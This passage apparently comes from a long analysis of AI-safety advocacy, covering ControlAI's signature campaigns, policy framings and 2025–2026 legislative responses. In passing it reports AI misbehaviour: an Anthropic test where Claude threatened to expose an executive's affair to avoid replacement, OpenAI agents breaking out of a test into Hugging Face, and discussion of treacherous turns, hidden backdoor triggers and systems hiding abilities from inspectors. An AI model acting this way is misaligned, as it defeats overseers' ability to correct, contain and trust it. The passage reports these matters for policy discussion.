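lgonza and a co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns to judge whether 125 signatures is a lot. They declared a conflict of interest because both belong to Torchbearer Community, which collaborates with ControlAI and which some ControlAI staff helped found. ControlAI also had a chance to comment on their draft. They concluded that ControlAI's recruitment was among the fastest and most efficient they found, and that giving it more money would be an excellent investment.

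The table covers the campaigns that come closest on speed or efficiency. The last column shows each yearly rate divided by the staff range lgonza gives.

| Campaign | What politicians did | Recruited per year | Advocacy staff | Per staff member per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Signed its statement | 94 | About 3 | 31 |
| People's Pledge (2011) | Backed a referendum on the EU | 87 | 3–5 | 17–29 |
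| The Big Ask (2005) | Signed a motion for a climate law | 118 | 10–20 | 6–12 |
| Zero Hour (2020) | Backed a climate and nature bill | 45 | 1–2 | 22–45 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group (2022) | Signed letters to a newspaper | 17 | 0.5–2 | 8–33 |

ControlAI does well here, but the claim that it was more efficient than Zero Hour is uncertain. It holds if Zero Hour had two full-time advocates, but not if it had one. Zero Hour also had about a dozen volunteers. ControlAI's rate depends on the start date. The comparison counts from December 2024, but García Martínez dates the first briefings and requests for signatures to September. Counting from September gives about 75 a year, which is slower than the People's Pledge.

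Comparing campaigns of different lengths was bound to make several of them look slow. Results UK, a development charity, has more than 375 parliamentarians in the groups it supports, but lgonza measures that total against 40 years of work. An organisation that old has spent much of its time keeping politicians it had already recruited and replacing those who left. ControlAI's 16 months cover only the early period, when a campaign can approach its most likely supporters first.

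According to the comparison, ControlAI had none of the advantages that the others had at launch, such as founders inside Parliament, famous supporters or public opinion already on their side. It did start without contacts, and superintelligence was a much stranger subject in Parliament than climate change. But it could show lawmakers the 2023 extinction statement, and the government had already promised the regulation ControlAI was asking for. ControlAI also cites its own polling with YouGov, in which 87% of the British public wanted developers to prove that AI systems are safe before release.

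The two campaigns that gathered signatures about as fast as ControlAI were the Big Ask, which led to the Climate Change Act of 2008, and the People's Pledge, which contributed to the Brexit referendum. Both built large public followings, and lgonza acknowledges that many campaigns stall between parliamentary support and law. All eight campaigns in the comparison were well known and fairly successful, so it can't show how often a campaign collects a hundred signatures and then achieves nothing.

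### Access to ministers

Most of ControlAI's signatories are backbenchers and peers. Some have held office, including former AI minister Viscount Camrose. But serving ministers have to defend government policy, so they can't easily sign a statement pressing the government to act. The British government also largely controls which bills Parliament has time to pass.

From late 2024 to the end of 2025, AI companies and their allies had at least 530 recorded meetings with ministers about AI, by lgonza's count, while ControlAI had about one. At the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which leads on AI, the companies and their allies had 314 meetings, or about five a week, and outnumbered everyone else by 8.7 to 1.

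The records don't include ministers' advisers or informal conversations, so the true gap could be larger or smaller. ControlAI has also briefed the prime minister's office, which may matter more than meeting a minister. Most companies don't meet ministers to dispute the extinction risk. A minister who spends an hour discussing where to put a data centre may hear nothing about superintelligence, but these meetings still take up ministers' time and leave them with a strong sense of what AI could do for growth.

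In September 2026, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister to back a ban on superintelligence, and the government replied that a ban wasn't the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Sobel introduced the bill they wanted, which ControlAI had drafted, as a private member's bill. Such bills very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

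### Canada, Germany and the United States

ControlAI has tried the same method abroad with very small teams. In Canada, one researcher, Samuel Buteau, led the work, and ControlAI reports briefing more than 120 MPs and senators in just over nine months. Its staff have also testified to two Senate and two House committees. Getting parliamentary committees to take evidence on superintelligence is probably the clearest success outside Britain.

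The Canadian statement goes further than the British one. It calls for Canada to negotiate an international "trust but verify" regime that would prohibit the development of superintelligent AI. It also attributes to scientists and company heads a warning that AI's extinction risk is "on par with nuclear war". The 2023 statement put AI alongside nuclear war as a priority but did not claim the two risks were equally large.

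More than 30 MPs and senators backed ControlAI's Canadian campaign to prohibit superintelligent AI at its launch in 2026, according to AI Governance Tracker's *Cross-party MPs and senators back ControlAI campaign to prohibit superintelligent AI*. ControlAI's list of supporters has only 13 entries, but in one of them Martin Champoux signs on behalf of all the Bloc Québécois MPs, so the total presumably counts the whole party. A party's joint support may matter more in a vote than the same number of separate signatures, but it doesn't mean that every Bloc MP heard the argument and found it convincing. The other 12 entries include Liberals, Conservatives and independents, so politicians from rival parties will at least sign a request for a ban.

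Germany was much further behind. In April 2026, ControlAI's German page named one supporter, Matthias David Mieves, and its text still called on Canada to negotiate the ban. The page was probably unfinished, so one name isn't a fair measure of how Germans responded.

In the United States, ControlAI had briefed 18 members of Congress, and staff in more than 90 offices, by May 2026, with little more than one full-time person. Its later totals are more than 100 members and staff briefed and 195,000 messages from constituents to elected officials. It has not published a list of American signatories like the British one. As in Wasil's meetings, most of the people it briefed were aides, who can't commit their bosses to anything.

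Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, rather than briefings, seems to have been the main cause of the biggest recent change in Congress, a bipartisan Senate bill. IAPP reported in September 2026 that, according to sources close to the bill, the resignation largely motivated it. Briefings may have made some offices readier to react, but ControlAI's figures can't show whether they did.

### Whether to start with extinction

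ControlAI tells lawmakers about extinction "without mincing words", as Miotti puts it. García Martínez says this is because parliamentarians deserve to hear what advocates believe, and because an advocate who tells each party something different will eventually be found out. Whether a lawmaker had a background in computer science or a child who worked in tech mattered more than party, although García Martínez had expected Labour and Conservative meetings to feel different.

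Early on, MPs and staffers told ControlAI that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction". More than 100 did, but that doesn't show that the word helped. A statement without it might have attracted many more signatures, or fewer because it gave people no reason to hurry.

Wasil came to favour "high-directness advocacy", trying to convey what you actually think rather than what will be well received. In Washington, Wasil found that other people working on AI safety discouraged it because they feared that clumsy newcomers would damage relationships that had taken years to build. Wasil thought this fear was reasonable but overdone, and accepted that some of the people who discouraged directness would lose influence if they were completely direct themselves.

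The Center for AI Policy combined the two approaches. It lobbied openly for laws against catastrophic risks, but met many new staffers through panels on AI and music, education or national security. Green-Lowe's theory is that people who look closely at any aspect of AI tend to notice some of the more threatening ones. This seems optimistic, since a staffer could listen to a discussion of AI and songwriting for an hour without wondering whether an AI might hide its goals. The panels make more sense as a way of meeting people, since the center could bring up catastrophic risks at the next meeting.

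PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI, gives its volunteers a sample agenda for a 30-minute meeting with a lawmaker. After five minutes of introductions, they spend ten on a story that starts with how quickly AI has improved and moves on to experts' worry about an existential risk. They also explain how the issue affects them as constituents, and then what the lawmaker can do. In this version, extinction comes up early, but after the account of AI's progress.

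In practice, advocates disagree less about whether to mention extinction than about when. They can honestly wait until the listener has the background, and ControlAI itself explains how companies train AI before it brings up scheming. But an advocate who never mentions extinction would fail Yudkowsky's old test, that a gentle introduction shouldn't seem like a lie afterwards.

Even blunt advocates often leave out the claim that a takeover would be sudden. An exception is Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to forecast AI progress at OpenAI and testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026. *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026) explains that the companies plan to automate AI research and puts the chance of this happening by the end of 2028 at about 50%. Kokotajlo said humans would then be like the board of directors of a company staffed entirely by AIs, relying on the AIs' explanations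 while everything happened "faster and faster". This comparison is a good answer to the British parliamentarian who trusted company boards to stop anything dangerous, and it conveys the speed of the change without technical vocabulary. But witnesses at a hearing don't ask senators to sign anything, so there is no count of how many Kokotajlo persuaded.

Advocates who convince a lawmaker still need to suggest something the lawmaker can do. Halfway through one briefing, a parliamentarian stopped García Martínez and asked, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" A lawmaker who wants better buses for constituents knows whom to call, but no single lawmaker can stop a company in California from building superintelligence. García Martínez now brings up next steps earlier. Wasil, whom many staffers asked for draft legislation, would bring a draft bill next time.

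## Security, competition and product safety as frames for officials

Advocates can give a lawmaker something to do by describing the danger as a kind of problem that governments already handle. Whether or not it is accurate, such a description helps an official if it puts the matter under their own committee or ministry, has a precedent, comes with an action and can be explained in a sentence voters will accept.

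The table compares the plain takeover argument with three ways of framing it.

| Frame | Who would handle it | Precedent | Ready action | Sentence for voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover, plainly put | Nobody in particular | None | Don't build superintelligence | "AI could kill everyone." |
| National security | Defence and intelligence committees | Nuclear weapons | Secret testing, limits on chip exports | "Keep it out of the wrong hands." |
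| Competition | Commerce and energy committees | The space race | More power stations, fewer rules | "We have to beat China." |
| Product safety | Consumer protection committees | Aircraft and medicines | Tests before release | "Prove it's safe first." |

### National security and the second race

The House Select Committee on China's *Chairman Moolenaar Calls Hearing on Securing America's Edge* (June 2025) announced a hearing on how the United States could outpace authoritarian governments in AI. Anyone who wanted to warn this committee that AI might escape everyone's control had to frame the warning around China.

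Mark Beall, who had helped launch the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, raised both competition with China and loss of control over AI when he spoke for the AI Policy Network on 25 June. According to the transcript in the House Select Committee on China's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), he told members that the United States was in two races with China. One was for commercial, military and political advantage, "the ancient game of great power politics played with new pieces". The other was toward superintelligence, which he described as "humanity against time" because people might lose control of what they built.

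The committee already liked most of Beall's requests, such as stopping chip smuggling and selling American AI abroad. Two came from the second race. He wanted a classified programme to measure the risk of losing control of AI, and a narrow dialogue with China if uncontrollable systems seemed imminent. The testing programme shows how this frame can help advocates, because it would examine American systems as well as foreign ones and a member could vote for it as ordinary defence work.

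The members' replies show that officials can hear a warning about losing control of AI as a reason to win the race. Beall had warned that there might be a crisis if *any* nation developed superintelligence today, "particularly a hostile Nation like the PRC". By that account, the United States could come first and still lose control. But Representative Dusty Johnson, a Republican, repeated the warning back to him as a claim that losing the race could trigger a global crisis. "We have got to win," Johnson concluded, and asked whether it was risky to put data centres abroad.

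Representative Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, made a similar change. He called for the urgency of the Manhattan Project and predicted that the first country to reach superintelligence would "set the rules for the rest of the world". His prediction assumes that the country could control its superintelligence, which Beall had questioned.

Of the 14 members of the House Select Committee on China who asked questions, four brought up AI acting outside human control. One was Neal Dunn, a Republican, who asked about an experiment at Anthropic. Researchers had given the company's Claude model a job at a fictional firm and let it read emails implying that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. In some runs, Claude threatened to expose the affair. Dunn asked whether he should worry. Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, said no, because American companies look for such behaviour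 and publish what they find. Clark had already told the committee, "We can manage this at home, but we can't manage this in China."

Dunn then asked whether an AI could behave one way for six months and another way afterwards. This is close to Bostrom's treacherous turn, but Dunn specified that he meant "the Chinese AI". Clark replied that a hidden trigger is very hard to find, and that checking one model would take a team about a month. Dunn said, "I am not sure I feel a lot better." They were now discussing a danger that a hostile programmer plants in a model. Screening foreign models could help with that, but not with an American model whose developers had misjudged its goals.

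Nathaniel Moran, another Republican, came closest to describing the step that would make a takeover sudden. He said AI would soon do its own research and write its own rules, sometimes in ways people couldn't control. Then he asked what red line "we cannot allow the Chinese to crossover". Beall answered that the danger starts when a system can build its own successors, whoever owns it. Moran agreed "absolutely" and finished by saying the country had to win the race.

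Only Jill Tokuda, a Democrat, clearly separated the danger from the question of who builds the system. She asked whether loss of control by any country, "including our own", could produce an independent AI that the whole world would have to deal with. Her time had run out, so she asked for written answers, and nobody replied in the room.

Advocates were pleased with the hearing. *Washington is waking up to AGI*, from the newsletter Transformer, described a level of awareness of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most mental work) that would have been unthinkable months earlier, though its writer admitted this might be wishful thinking. *Congress Asks Better Questions*, a more critical commentary, quoted Peter Wildeford calling the hearing the most "AGI-serious" discussion in the history of Congress, but found that most of the talk was about winning.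 The Associated Press report, *Bipartisan bill seeks to ban Chinese AI from federal agencies* (Tang, 2025), led instead with the proposed ban and the promise to beat China.

This evidence is all anecdotal, and it does little to show that Beall's framing changed anyone's mind. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat and the fourth member to raise loss of control, showed a clip from *The Matrix* and warned of a "rogue AI army" in his opening statement, before Beall had spoken. Dunn had read about the blackmail experiment in Clark's newsletter. At a later hearing, the committee returned to its usual subject. *Transcript of Representative André Carson's Opening Statement* gives that hearing's title as "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge".

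The cyber incidents of summer 2026 may have done more than Beall's distinction to make officials see loss of control as a domestic problem. That September, IAPP reported that lawmakers in both parties were floating proposals as concern grew that developers were losing control of their most advanced models. The models that broke into Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI, so officials could not easily treat that case as a Chinese problem.

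### Competition as a reason to go faster

Describing AI as a race makes speeding up the obvious advice. Thomas Mahnken, who runs a defence think tank, gave that advice at Beall's hearing. He said the United States could fail if it listened to its fears and slowed down enough for China to overtake it. He worried more that Americans would "tie ourselves in knots" over everything that could happen, and he suspected that nobody in China was having a similar conversation about the risks.

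Other officials have used the same reasoning. Michael Kuiken, a member of a commission that advises Congress on China, argued that it was critical for the United States to reach AGI first (Axios, *US-China commission pushes race to AGI*, 2025). Representative Brian Babin wrote in *Trump sees the China threat* (2026) that winning depended on "smart policy, not government control". When alarm spread through Washington in September 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson ruled out a moratorium on AI development, saying that losing the lead would have national security implications "for every American family" (Reuters, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*, 2026).

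That phrase explains much of the frame's appeal. A voter who has never thought about superintelligence can understand losing to China, and an official can talk about it without sounding strange. But in the same remarks Johnson also called for independent auditors and for transparency from developers. *Thune sees role for Congress on AI* (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026) quotes the Senate majority leader, John Thune, saying both that the country was in a race with China and that guardrails for the most advanced models "make sense to me". The competition frame seems to leave room for modest rules, but it leaves very little for a pause, which many people who expect a sudden takeover want most.

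Some arithmetic shows why winning the race doesn't answer their worry:

chance of losing control = P(US first) × P(control lost if US first) + P(China first) × P(control lost if China first)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the United States has a 70% chance of building superintelligence before China, and that the chance of losing control of it is 20% if the United States builds it first and 30% if China does. The overall chance of losing control is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 23%. If the United States were certain to win, the overall chance would fall only to 20%. If American companies made certain of winning by skipping safety tests, and this raised their own chance of losing control to 25%, the overall chance would also be 25%, higher than the original 23%. A legislator may also have good reason to fear what China's government would do with an AI that it *could* control, but that fear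 concerns Beall's first race.

Beall offered a way to be careful without giving up the lead. He told the committee that the gap between the United States and China is what matters, so the United States could widen it by slowing China down instead of only speeding itself up. A country that is a year ahead can spend six months on testing and still finish first. This is politically difficult because officials would have to believe in the lead and be willing to use part of it for testing, and an official who is told that China is catching up will probably want to keep all of it.

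Officials can take very advanced AI seriously without worrying about controlling it. *What Washington Says About AGI*, from January 2026, used one AI model to research the public statements of every member of Congress and another to score them. It found that both parties were preoccupied with China and that roughly 20 members took AGI seriously. Of the 21 members it lists, seven were concerned only or mostly with losing the race. One of them, Nancy Mace, said that if America fell behind, "all other risks will seem tame by comparison". The post describes its scores as noisy, and the model found no substantial quotes about AI for 151 members. Its evidence also overlaps with Beall's hearing, the source of its quotes from Krishnamoorthi and Tokuda.

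The popularity of the China frame doesn't show that it persuades officials better than other frames. In the Schiffs' experiment on statehouses, legislators responded equally well to emails about competition and about ethics. The frame also doesn't seem to have come from voters. *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) compared about five million Twitter messages on AI with posts by members of two earlier Congresses. Public discussion of economics tended to come before congressional attention, but discussion of geopolitics or ethics did not. This is weak evidence, because the data predate ChatGPT and Twitter users aren't typical voters, but it fits Trippenbach and colleagues' finding that jobs was the theme most likely to move the public.

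Mahnken's suspicion about China also looks weaker now. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reports that at a White House summit in September 2026, Xi Jinping urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Donald Trump resisted curbs. Xi's words may not match what Chinese laboratories do, but Chinese leaders are at least willing to discuss the risk. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two leaders agreed on a channel for discussing AI safety. The channel resembles the dialogue Beall had proposed 15 months earlier, though the report doesn't connect it to that proposal.

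The leaders also agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". This may do little for advocates if the leaders use the term for the whole technology, including today's chatbots, because it then no longer distinguishes the systems that Beall was warning about.

### The product-safety argument

The third frame avoids China and can avoid the word "extinction". Its usual comparisons are with bridges, medicines and aircraft, and the reasoning goes like this:

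1. Before the public uses a bridge, a medicine or an aircraft, its makers have to show that it is safe enough.
2. They have to do this because a failure could kill people who have no way of checking the product themselves.
3. A failure of a very advanced AI could kill far more people.
4. Nobody can yet show that such an AI would be safe.
5. So companies shouldn't release one until they can.

Krishnamoorthi used the short version of this argument with the House Select Committee on China. He said that AI, whether American or Chinese, "should not be released until we know it is safe", and called this common sense. The argument works well for an official because the maker has to prove that the AI is safe, so the official doesn't have to prove that it is dangerous.

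It also needs much less agreement about how likely a catastrophe is. The sceptical forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's project put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12%, or about one in 830. Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman studying for a master's degree in machine learning, reasons that a one-in-a-thousand chance would be enough to take the risk seriously because "one in a 1000 happens" (quoted in *What Washington Says About AGI*). On this view, an advocate can ask sceptics what risk they would accept in an aircraft instead of trying to raise their estimate.

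The strongest objection is that safety rules for ordinary products depend on knowing how those products fail. Engineers have load tables for steel and records of earlier collapses. Drug companies run trials. If a product has a chance p of causing a disaster each time someone uses it, the chance of n uses without one is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a system is used n times without a disaster, we can be 95% confident only that the rate of disasters per use is below about 3 ÷ n. After 3,000 uses, that limit is about one in 1,000. Lowering it to one in a million would take about three million uses without a disaster. This calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use, which would not be true if the AI made a treacherous turn.

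Beall told Moran that AI systems are grown, not built, and that "there is no science here. It is alchemy". Officials can conclude from this either that nobody can write a sensible safety standard yet, or that nobody should release the product, since regulators wouldn't approve a medicine whose maker had no idea what it does. The second conclusion seems better to me for systems that might be beyond human control. But regulators distrust untested medicines partly because such medicines have hurt people, and no superintelligence has hurt anyone. An official who doubts that one could hurt people will see no failure to guard against. The frame shifts the burden of proof, but it still works only if the listener accepts premise 3.

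Ro Khanna, a Democrat, asked Clark at the same hearing whether the principle should become a rule, with some mandatory third-party checking of high-risk AI. Clark thought it was too early, because companies and government first had to design the tests and agree on them. He hoped they would do this within a year, which would have been only months before he expected extremely powerful AI to arrive, in late 2026 or early 2027.

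Clark also said that companies were designing the tests with the government. That is reasonable, since companies know their systems best, but it gives suspicious officials another reason to doubt them. Prior (2026), in *Republican Lawmakers Question Big Tech's AI Doomsday Warnings*, reported growing Republican scepticism about why industry leaders were giving such warnings.

When Dusty Johnson suggested that safety and speed conflict, Clark replied that airbags and seat belts had made people more willing to buy cars, and that making AI safer would likewise help American companies sell it. Johnson said he wanted to believe this, then asked Mahnken whether too much emphasis on safety could slow the country down, and Mahnken answered, "Absolutely." *Congress Asks Better Questions* agrees with Clark for now, because businesses want AI they can trust, but expects more serious trade-offs later.

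I think the car comparison fails for a takeover in particular. Buyers pay for a seat belt because it protects them. A company that spent a billion dollars making human extinction less likely would protect everyone, including its competitors' customers, and could charge its own customers for only a tiny part of the benefit. Markets usually supply too little of that kind of safety, which is an argument for rules.

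Framing AI as a product safety issue also changes the original claim, because it implies that the danger begins at release. That is mostly right for a medicine, since a pill in a laboratory hurts nobody. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so while OpenAI was testing them, so a law requiring tests before release would have required more of the activity that went wrong. To deal with a takeover, a rule would have to cover how companies train and contain a system long before it becomes a product.

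The frame can also hide how much an advocate is asking for, so legislators may support a bill as common sense without realizing how much it would restrict. Krishnamoorthi's proposed AGI Safety Act would require AGI to be "aligned with human values" and to obey the laws that apply to people. *Congress Asks Better Questions* points out that nobody knows how to ensure either. If courts took the requirement literally, the act would ban AGI until somebody solved alignment, which is close to what MIRI asked the Senate for in 2023.

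### The case against talking about doomsday

Beyer's reasoning about small chances could also have stopped the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. Hodan Omaar (2023), in *Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios*, used the case to criticise how people talk about AI. Omaar, an analyst at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, was a guest at the same Senate forum as Bourgon.

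Omaar criticized the phrase "God-like AI", from a widely read 2023 article by the investor Ian Hogarth. Critics have long accused scientists of playing God, for example in genetic engineering and artificial insemination. The accusation turns a dispute about evidence into one about human arrogance, and leaves out what the research could achieve. The press called CERN's Large Hadron Collider a "God machine", and physicists published papers on whether an experiment could destroy the planet, a question CERN still answers on its website. No dangerous black hole appeared, and Omaar argued that halting the research to avoid one would have been a mistake.

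Omaar thought policymakers had to deal with the possible risk from AGI, because some experts warn of it, others dismiss the warnings, and policymakers can't tell who is right. But Omaar complained that apocalyptic language prevents "good-faith efforts" to do so. This position is stronger than flat denial because a senator can accept it without assuming that the worried experts are wrong.

The more familiar criticism is that talk of doomsday diverts officials from harms they could reduce. Haven made it at the same forum, and the 2025 Brookings commentary echoed it. In his opening statement, Krishnamoorthi described one such harm, a therapy chatbot that had told a teenager it "sounds perfect" to get rid of his parents, and said that the Illinois legislature had just passed a bill to ban such chatbots. Legislators can see this harm, name the product and check later whether the ban worked, none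 of which they can do with superintelligence.

The evidence that talk of doomsday diverts officials from present harms is as anecdotal as the evidence that advocates' frames succeed. Superintelligence took up a small part of Beall's 100-minute hearing. Only one member, Shontel Brown, spent all her time on American workers, but if anything crowded out present harms that morning, it was mainly China. In September 2026, when alarm about extinction was at its height, Kight and colleagues reported that the House still expected to vote that week on protecting households from the cost of powering data centres.

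Advocates can also reply that present faults and future dangers are partly the same problem. Tokuda told the committee that people were already struggling to manage models that make things up and behave unpredictably, and that these were probably the simplest systems they would ever have to manage. A regulator who learns to test a therapy chatbot properly will have staff and methods for testing something more dangerous. This is a good reason to support work on present harms, but those methods may not work on a system that, unlike the chatbot, is trying to fool the regulator.

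The collider is a weaker precedent than it looks, because physicists had a specific reason not to worry. Cosmic rays, some with more energy than the collider can produce, have been hitting the Earth and other bodies for billions of years without destroying the planet. Nobody has a comparable record for machines more intelligent than people, and advocates would find it much harder to make their case if such a record existed.

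Omaar proposed an institute modelled on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. It would develop tests for AGI, watch for signs that somebody had built it, and plan what to do next. Companies would take part voluntarily, and whistleblowers could report to it. A senator could fund the institute without believing that AGI was close or describing AI as godlike. It would be most useful if AI improved slowly enough for people to respond to a warning. In a sudden takeover, the warning might come too late for the government to use the plan.

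## What legislators did after the warnings of September 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and warned that AI could kill everyone. At the time, the US House of Representatives had four days of sessions left before the November elections. Within three days of the warning, dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action. By early December, Congress had enacted none of the bills they were promoting, and the British government had refused to support a ban on superintelligence.

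Autumn 2026 was the biggest test so far of how legislators respond to warnings of an AI takeover, because the warnings reached almost all of them in the same week. But between July and November, AI agents broke out of a test at OpenAI, insiders at Anthropic warned of extinction, voters turned against data centres and Americans elected a new Congress. The effects of these events are hard to separate, because no group of legislators went through only one of them. Dates help a little, since a warning can't have caused a bill that already existed.

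### Washington in September

Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, asked on 9 September for a special session on AI. Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026) quotes Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, who wrote that Washington "needs to wake up". It also reports that Republican Senator Ted Cruz pointed to legislation on AI's "catastrophic risks" on a television talk show. By 11 September, most of the members calling for action were Democrats, with a handful of Republicans, and Solender described them as at the "concepts of a plan" stage. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI, which Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, had privately suggested to his party's leaders.

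Republicans controlled both chambers, and their leaders were in no hurry to legislate. House Speaker Mike Johnson said on 13 September that Congress should "not smother American innovation". He planned a vote on a narrow bill about data centres, but nothing broader, before a six-week recess. The next day President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX" (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). House Minority Leader Hakeem Jeffries, a Democrat, couldn't schedule a vote but wanted Congress to "act urgently" (ABC News, *House Democratic Leader Jeffries calls on lawmakers to 'act urgently' on AI*, 2026).

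Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, asked for a classified briefing on how officials were testing powerful models, restricting technology transfers to China and preparing for cyberattacks that use AI (*Schumer seeks classified Senate briefing on AI risks and China*, 2026). Departments could answer those questions, but nobody in government was responsible for answering Coxon's.

Members of Congress had already introduced dozens of AI bills, some of them meant to help the industry grow (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Eleven had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

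### What the main bills would do

| Bill | Introduced | Main provision | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal (US Senate) | 2025 | A federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems | Not enacted |
| AI Kill Switch Act (US House) | 23 July 2026 | Companies must be able to shut down their largest systems | Not enacted |
| FRONTIER Act (US House) | 23 July 2026 | Audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk | Not enacted, with a revision promised |
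| Artificial Superintelligence Bill (UK) | 8 September 2026 | A ban on superintelligence | Not enacted, and opposed by the government |
| Sanders–Casar (US) | 23 September 2026 | A ban on superintelligence and a pause on the most advanced AI | Not enacted |

Lieu wrote the kill switch bill with Nathaniel Moran, the Texas Republican who had asked Mark Beall about China's red lines. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it covers any system that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned at least $500 million in the previous year for an operator offering it to others. Companies would have to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days, and the department could order them to slow the system or shut it down. The penalty for defying an emergency order would be up to $20 million a day, while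 a company that just met the revenue test would earn about $1.4 million a day from the system.

Yet the bill wouldn't have covered the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI had disclosed two days before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill. The break-in began in a test, and the bill exempts incidents during structured testing. The bill also applies only to systems that a company offers to others, and OpenAI hadn't released the model involved. Fifteen days is a long time to wait for a report if a takeover is sudden, and a kill switch is useless against a system that has copied itself elsewhere. The bill would do more against clumsy agents and criminals.

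The bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar comes much closer to what MIRI asked of the Senate in 2023. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill would permanently ban any system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out "the destruction or disempowerment of humanity". It would also halt development of the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Some violations could bring 20 years in prison. Several AI company employees endorsed the bill, including a Google DeepMind engineer who thought an existential catastrophe was the "most likely outcome" of the current path.

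The second half of that definition would be hard to enforce, because inspectors would have to find out what a system could do, and a system that hid its abilities might pass inspection. The first half avoids this problem but is vague, since programs already exceed humans at chess and arithmetic.

### Separating the causes

Much of this legislation predated the alarm. The FRONTIER Act, whose sponsors include the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, grew out of a draft they had published in June, before the public knew about the Hugging Face incident or Coxon. Bans on superintelligence were also already being prepared in both countries. Perrigo (2026) described them in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, published on 8 September, the day of Coxon's post.

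The incident itself also prompted legislators to act. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, responded by asking for the FRONTIER Act to include rules on containing AI models. Kelley (2026) reported this in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* on 24 August, two weeks before Coxon resigned. The kill switch bill looks like a response too, but Lieu and Moran may have had it ready, since few people draft a bill in two days. In mid-September, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal cited the incidents as evidence in a letter pressing for a vote on their bill. They wrote that "rogue AI agent swarms" had "removed lingering doubts" that agents could wreak havoc on the country's computer systems.

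The insiders' warnings mainly brought attention to proposals that legislators already had, although IAPP's sources traced the bipartisan Senate bill to Coxon's resignation. Such attention can suddenly bring supporters to a sponsor who has spent months looking for them. But Hawley and Blumenthal based their argument on something that had already happened, and a colleague could agree with them about computer security without expecting a takeover.

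Anger over data centres probably influenced Republican leaders most, since a bill about data centres was the only one Johnson planned to bring to the floor before the recess. Members had been hearing about electricity bills for months, while Coxon's warning was two days old.

### Westminster

Before he asked for a ban, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed the amendment on emergency shutdown powers, which the Commons still hadn't considered by early May. It resembled Lieu's kill switch, but Sobel attached it to a bill the government wanted to pass. This gave it a better chance of reaching a vote than a separate bill would have had, although a government with a majority can vote an amendment down.

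Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Bill on 8 September, under a rule that gives a backbench MP ten minutes to argue for a new law. MPs must book these slots in advance, so the bill can't have been a reaction to Coxon's post that day. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham in support. According to Stan, the signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, who once ran the civil service. The signatories also asked Burnham to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to build "a coalition of the willing" behind an international agreement.

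In May, after about 17 months of recruiting, ControlAI's older and much milder statement had 93 supporters in Westminster. A letter asking for an outright ban attracted at least three-quarters as many names. Most of the people who signed the letter may have already signed the statement, but if so, many of the statement's supporters were willing to go considerably further.

The government rejected the bill but was exploring future interventions, according to *UK lawmakers urge Andy Burnham to ban superintelligent AI*, BriefTea's digest of the Guardian's report. In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that the government wanted to lead other countries on AI regulation but couldn't agree how far rules should go or which risks they should address. Ministers in that position can refuse a ban without disputing that AI is dangerous.

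On 14 September, the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights gave legislators another set of priorities when it called for a comprehensive AI bill. The News International's *UK Parliament urges comprehensive AI bill to tackle human rights threats* (2026) presents the call as following a panic about extinction. Parliamentary committees usually take months to produce their reports, so the timing was probably a coincidence.

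The Commons scheduled the next stage of Sobel's bill, its second reading, for Friday 13 November. Bills like this one wait behind others on a Friday, and if time runs out, a single objection is enough to block them. On 18 November, Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, announced a debate led by Lake, an MP from the Welsh party Plaid Cymru. If that debate was the first, the Commons can't have debated Sobel's bill on 13 November. But it may not have been the first, because in October Mansfield (2026), in *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*, had already announced a debate in which Lake would ask for limits on superintelligence.

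Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and SNP legislators signed the letter to Burnham even though Britain had no general election that autumn, so legislators can demand a ban without an election approaching. However, ControlAI had been recruiting supporters in Britain for two years.

### What the American election changed

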